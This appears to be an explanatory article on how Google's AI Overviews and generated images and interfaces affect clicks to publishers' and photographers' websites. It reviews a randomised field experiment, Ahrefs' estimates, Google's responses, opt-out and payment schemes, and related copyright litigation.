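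Inspired Taste also objected that the cartoons were "extremely oversimplified". Cutting a raw spaghetti squash can be dangerous, and the site's article has a section and a video on how to do it safely. It also explains how to add flavour with herbs and cook the squash faster in a microwave. A short row of cartoons has little room for any of this. Any picture that gives instructions has the same problem, even if the user asked for it, and a beginner may not notice a missing step.

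The third complaint was about credit. An AI Overview cites websites, so a reader might think one of them drew the cartoons and blame a careful cook for bad advice. This is less likely when the user requested the picture, unless they share a screenshot of the whole overview, including the links. A clear label on the picture would mostly solve this problem, but it wouldn't bring back the lost visits or the missing safety advice.

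### Layouts and tools that nobody requested

Two days after Stein's statement, Google announced another kind of unrequested visual. Verma (2026), *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search*, gives the example of a search for "ph scale", which can now produce an interactive visual in an AI Overview. A follow-up request, such as to plot citrus fruits on the scale, leads to a more specialised version in AI Mode.

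Google calls this generative UI (user interface). The model builds a small web page with working scripts for a single query, and can use search and image tools, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages*. Unlike the fixed picture of squash cartoons, a generated interface can have buttons and sliders. Southern notes that the model decides when an interactive tool would help, and that Google hasn't said which types of query will trigger the feature. AI Overviews can therefore still show visuals that users didn't request, even though the recipe test has ended.

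Owners of calculator websites have the most obvious reason to worry. A mortgage calculator applies a public formula to numbers the user types in, so Google's software can easily build another one. A tool that depends on private data or the user's account is harder to copy.

Google has some evidence that people like the generated pages. Its researchers showed participants several responses to the same prompt and asked which they preferred. Participants preferred the generated page to the top Google result in 90% of comparisons on the main set of prompts, but those prompts came from a site for testing chatbots and didn't look much like ordinary searches. On prompts from people seeking information, they preferred the generated page 73.5% of the time and the top result 19%. Google also paid freelancers to build pages for the study, at only $100 to $130 each. Participants preferred the freelancers'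 pages in 50% of comparisons and the generated ones in 35.3%, with the rest tied.

The participants saw finished pages, so they didn't wait the minute or two that the research version often took. Even so, the results suggest that some users benefit when Google builds a tool for them. A similar benefit from ordinary AI Overviews has been harder to find.

### A randomised experiment on clicks

The best evidence on how AI Overviews affect websites comes from a field experiment by Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University, who changed what people saw during their normal browsing. The April draft of their paper, *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), describes the design. They revised the paper in June.

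The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. The researchers also checked 20 days of browsing history to exclude people who rarely used the computer for anything but surveys. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening, 1,065 took part, according to PPC Land.

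Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded searches and clicks for two weeks, between 7 January and 10 February 2026. It also put each person into one of three groups at random:

- 396 people saw Google's normal results, including AI Overviews.
- 374 people saw the same results without AI Overviews.
- 295 people went to AI Mode whenever they searched.

For people in the second group, the extension deleted each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in the first two groups later said they hadn't noticed any change or weren't sure. This matters because people who know what a study is testing may change their behaviour.

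Agarwal and Sen estimated the effect with a simple regression:

clicksᵢₛ = γ + β × Tᵢ + εᵢₛ

clicksᵢₛ is the number of clicks person i made on ordinary, unpaid links to other websites after search s. Tᵢ is 1 if the extension hid overviews from that person and 0 if it didn't. γ is the average number of clicks with overviews, β is the change from hiding them, and εᵢₛ covers all other differences between searches. Because the extension assigned people to groups at random, β should reflect the effect of hiding overviews rather than prior differences between the people.

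The main comparison uses only searches for which Google would have shown an overview, about 41% of the total. In the revised paper, people who saw overviews made 0.37 clicks per search, and people who didn't made 0.62. The estimate of β is therefore about 0.25, and the share of clicks lost is:

(0.62 − 0.37) / 0.62 ≈ 40%

The exact figure is 39.8%, up from 38% in the April draft. The abstract for a July seminar (Agarwal, 2026, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*) also gives 39.8%, so news reports that use this number are following the newer version. The share of searches that led to no outside website rose from 54% to 73%. Clicks on ads didn't change measurably.

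Searches that wouldn't have produced an overview are a useful check because the extension had nothing to remove. In the April draft, the two groups made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks on those searches, a gap small enough to be chance. The gap would probably have been larger if the extension had affected behaviour in some other way.

Across all searches in the April draft, with or without an overview, people made 0.52 clicks per search when they could see overviews and 0.64 when they couldn't. That is a fall of about 19%, so the 40% doesn't apply to all of Google's traffic to websites. A site that answers factual questions could lose much more than 19%, because the effect was large for informational searches. The researchers found no clear effect for searches in which people wanted a particular website or meant to buy something, although they had fewer of those to study.

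Nearly all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page. In the April draft, hiding one of these raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Google places most overviews at the top, but it doesn't choose the position at random. The searches that produce a lower overview may be ones where people want to visit a website anyway, so moving every overview down the page might not remove the whole effect.

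### Did websites lose only the worst visits?

Losing 40% of clicks would matter less if the lost visitors would have left at once. Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, made a similar argument in a 2026 interview, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. She said that AI Overviews mostly cut "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, grabs a quick fact and leaves.

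The experiment can be used to test her claim. Suppose 20% of clicks are bounces when people can see overviews, which is about 7 of the 37 clicks for every 100 searches with an overview. Hiding the overviews adds 25 clicks. If all of those were bounces, the bounce rate would rise from 20% to 52%, or 32 of 62 clicks.

In the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the two groups in how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else, or how long they stayed on the page. The extra visitors seem to have been about as interested as the others, which is strong evidence against Reid's claim for the kind of people in the study. The researchers didn't measure revenue, so the results don't show how much money websites lost.

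They also asked participants how satisfied they were with Google, how good the information was and how easy it was to find. Both groups averaged about 4 on a five-point scale for all three, so people didn't miss the overviews enough to affect their ratings. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reported the findings under a headline saying that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing". That overstates the result, because an overview might save someone ten seconds on a search without changing how they rate Google two weeks later.

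The results for AI Mode point to a larger loss of traffic but are less reliable. People who stayed in that group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, against about 0.53 for people using normal Google. Many others dropped out or found ways around the extension, so those who remained were no longer a random sample. They also rated their overall satisfaction with Google more than a point lower, and the people who left were probably even less satisfied.

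### Ahrefs' estimates

Before the experiment, the most widely quoted figures came from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for analysing search traffic. Law, in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%*, reported its first estimate in April 2025. An update, Law (2026), *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, raised it the following February. (The experiment also produced a figure of 34.5%, but that was the increase in searches without an outside click.)

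Ahrefs compared 150,000 search terms that produced an AI Overview with 150,000 informational terms that didn't. It looked at the click-through rate of the top-ranked page before and after Google introduced overviews. The newer estimate uses these rates:

| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI Overview by 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Without an AI Overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |

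Click-through rates fell by almost half even where there was no overview. Law assumed that the terms with overviews would otherwise have followed the same trend:

expected rate = 7.26% × (3.89 / 7.57) ≈ 3.73%

The actual rate was 1.57%, which is 58% lower than expected.

This is better than a plain before-and-after comparison, which would have included the entire drop from 7.3% to 1.6% in the estimated effect of overviews. But the design is still weaker than that of the experiment, because Google chose which terms got an overview, presumably favouring questions that a short summary can answer. People might have clicked less on those results anyway, because other features on the page improved or because they took the same questions to chatbots. Law therefore calls the result a correlation in the text, although he wrote in the headline that overviews "reduce" clicks.

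The increase from 34.5% to 58% doesn't prove that the effect grew by that much either. The older estimate covers one year and the newer one covers two, and each used the search terms that had overviews at the time. Both measure only the top-ranked page, whereas Agarwal and Sen counted clicks on every unpaid result. The experiment's 39.8% falls between the two and is the best single estimate for searches that show an overview.

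### Google's reply

Google gave its fullest public answer in August 2025, before both the 58% estimate and the experiment. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that people were searching more than ever and that Google still sent billions of clicks to websites every day. She described total unpaid clicks as "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and blamed reports of steep declines on flawed methods, isolated examples or changes that predated the AI features. *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*, a blog post on her claims, objects that she never explains what "relatively stable" means.

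Reid could be right about total clicks even if each overview reduces clicks to websites. If clicks per search fall by 19%, Google needs about 23% more searches to send the same number of people to websites (1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23). Searches might grow that much for reasons unrelated to overviews, in which case websites would still have received more visits without overviews.

Her argument would be stronger if overviews themselves made people search more. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In the April draft, people without overviews made about 5 fewer searches over the two weeks than the other group's average of 98, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. The difference in total clicks is clearer. On searches that triggered an overview, each person made about 16 outside clicks in two weeks with overviews visible and 23.5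 with them hidden.

On 1 December 2026, Google added clicks and click-through rates to the AI reports in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. Google says that half of the sites that appear in its AI search features every day get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall, which means that about half don't. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) reports that most of the sites he checked didn't get a higher rate, though he warns that they aren't a fair sample. The reports also can't show how many people would have visited a site if Google hadn't displayed an AI answer.

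### No measurement of generated pictures

None of these studies isolates the effect of generated pictures. Agarwal and Sen finished collecting data five months before Google announced the July feature, and Ahrefs' newer figures end in December 2025. When Search Engine Journal looked at Search Console in August, the AI report didn't separate generated interfaces from ordinary overviews.

The 39.8% figure compares an overview with no overview, so it doesn't measure the effect of the squash cartoons, which were added to a written summary that may already have kept most readers from clicking. The additional loss of clicks could be small, or it could be large if people had been visiting recipe sites mainly to see what each step looks like.

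The effect of requested pictures on websites is even harder to predict. Someone who types "draw a capybara" might otherwise have browsed image results, opened a different AI tool or given up. Only browsing image results could have led them to a photographer's site.

Agarwal and Sen's method could settle the question fairly easily. A browser extension could hide the picture, but not the written overview, for half of the participants. Any difference in clicks would then be due to the picture.

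### Getty and the "View Image" button

Photographers had a similar dispute with Google long before it could generate pictures. In 2013, Google Images began showing large copies of photographs on the results page. A "View Image" button opened the picture file without the web page around it. Getty Images, one of the world's largest photo agencies, complained to the European Commission in 2016 that Google's display of large pictures kept people away from the sites that hosted them and made copying easier.

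Google and Getty announced a licensing deal in February 2018, and Getty withdrew its complaint. A few days later, Google removed the "View Image" button but kept the "Visit" button, which opens the page hosting the picture. People could still open the file by right-clicking, so the change made copying only slightly less convenient and did more to encourage visits than to deter copying.

Generated pictures have no host page, so a "Visit" button wouldn't help. A model may have learned from millions of photographs without closely copying any one of them, so there is no obvious photographer to send users to. The people whose work trained the model would need another remedy, such as payment or control over how their pictures are used.

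### Opting out and what it costs

Website owners had little control over AI Overviews before 2026. They could block Google from showing extracts of their pages, but this also removed the text from their ordinary search listings. In the US monopoly case over Google Search, Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to order a better option for publishers. Radsch quotes his explanation that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". She argues that Agarwal and Sen have since supplied the missing evidence, too late for that case but in time for the authorities in the EU, the UK, Brazil and India that are examining Google's AI search.

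Pressure from the UK's competition regulator had more effect. In January 2026, the regulator proposed giving publishers more control. Google said it would test new controls in the UK before releasing them worldwide (Stronach, *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*). By 1 August, Google was rolling out the opt-out (Southern, 2026, *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*).

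One site opted out of Google's AI features to see how many clicks they had been sending. It lost an estimated 21% of its clicks from Google, though it may have regained a few of those clicks through its regular listings (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*). A similar site with 10,000 visits a month from Google could lose up to 2,100 of them by opting out.

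Other sites may have much less to lose. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside AI Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks in their data. The site in Southern's report also counted clicks from AI Mode, and a single site can easily differ from the average. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 American adults for a month and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview.

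A more basic weakness of opting out is that the AI Overview usually stays. If Inspired Taste leaves, Google can still summarise spaghetti squash recipes from other sites. Inspired Taste loses its link in the overview, and the overview still keeps readers away from the results below. A site would gain much more if all its competitors left too, since Google might then have too little material for a good answer. But each competitor has a reason to stay and collect the remaining clicks. Agarwal and Sen add that nobody knows yet whether leaving will affect a site's ordinary ranking in the long run.

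The opt-out may be even less useful to photographers, because leaving Google's AI features today doesn't remove anything an existing image model has already learned from their pictures.

### The payment pilot

Google is also reportedly running an "AI contribution pilot", which pays about 100 publishers when Google uses their content in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. Schwartz (2026) summarises the report, by The Information, in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*.

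The payments varied more than the headline suggests. The Information reported the figure of less than 0.1% of advertising revenue for several small and midsize sites, not for all 100. One publisher was earning more than $1 million a year. Another had received $50,000 to $60,000 after a few months, and some smaller sites had made less than $1,000 over several months. Some participants told The Information that they didn't know how Google calculated the amounts, which changed from month to month without explanation.

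According to Google's help page, a publisher earns money when its content "contributes significantly to the creation of AI-generated responses". Under the pilot, Google doesn't pay if it uses a page only to confirm a fact or adds a link to the page after writing the answer. A site could therefore appear among an overview's sources without being paid.

The rule would probably also exclude most people whose photographs helped train an image model, because it provides payment for web content that influences a particular response. A picture of a capybara generated from a typed request may not use any web page. The squash cartoons would be more likely to qualify if Google's software had worked out the steps from recipe sites. Even then, the payment might go to those sites, and an illustrator whose style the cartoons resembled would get nothing.

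Agarwal and Sen doubt that payments can replace visits. A visitor may subscribe, join a mailing list or come back directly next time, and a fee for each answer doesn't make up for losing those benefits. Large publishers can also bargain for better terms than small ones. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, told The Guardian that the UK controls include no way for publishers to earn money, and that publishers find it hard to work out what their content is worth to an AI company.

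### Copyright suits

In April 2024, the photographer Jingna Zhang and the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Hope Larson and Jessica Fink sued Google in California, alleging that it had copied their work without permission to train Imagen, an image model that predates Nano Banana. The court later combined their case with one brought by writers. In January 2026, when the publishers Hachette and Cengage asked to join, the case was still a proposed class action, and the court had not yet decided whether Google's training was lawful.

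Google's main defence in such cases is fair use, the part of US law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other factors, whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the market for it. In June 2025, two federal judges in the same California district sided with AI companies on training language models with books, but they disagreed about market harm. William Alsup compared competition from AI-written books to competition from schoolchildren who learn to write well. Vince Chhabria thought that competition from large numbers of AI-made works could weigh heavily against fair use if authors had evidence of it, but the authors in his case did not.

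The second view would help the artists more, because an image model can produce substitutes for stock photographs and illustrations very cheaply. Agarwal and Sen suggest that their results might help courts consider market effects, but stress that the experiment doesn't show whether any particular use is legal. It also measured visits to websites, not sales of pictures.

Getty has also sued, but its cases in the UK and the US were against Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, not Google. In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty's main remaining copyright claim because the model didn't store copies of its photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training, partly because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The ruling therefore left open whether a company may train an image model in the UK on photographs without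 permission.

In December 2025, Disney sent Google a letter demanding that it stop producing AI images of Disney characters. A dispute over a picture of a famous character is simpler than one over AI training, because a judge can compare the picture with the original. Most photographers have no character that a judge would recognise, so their claims depend much more on what courts decide about training.
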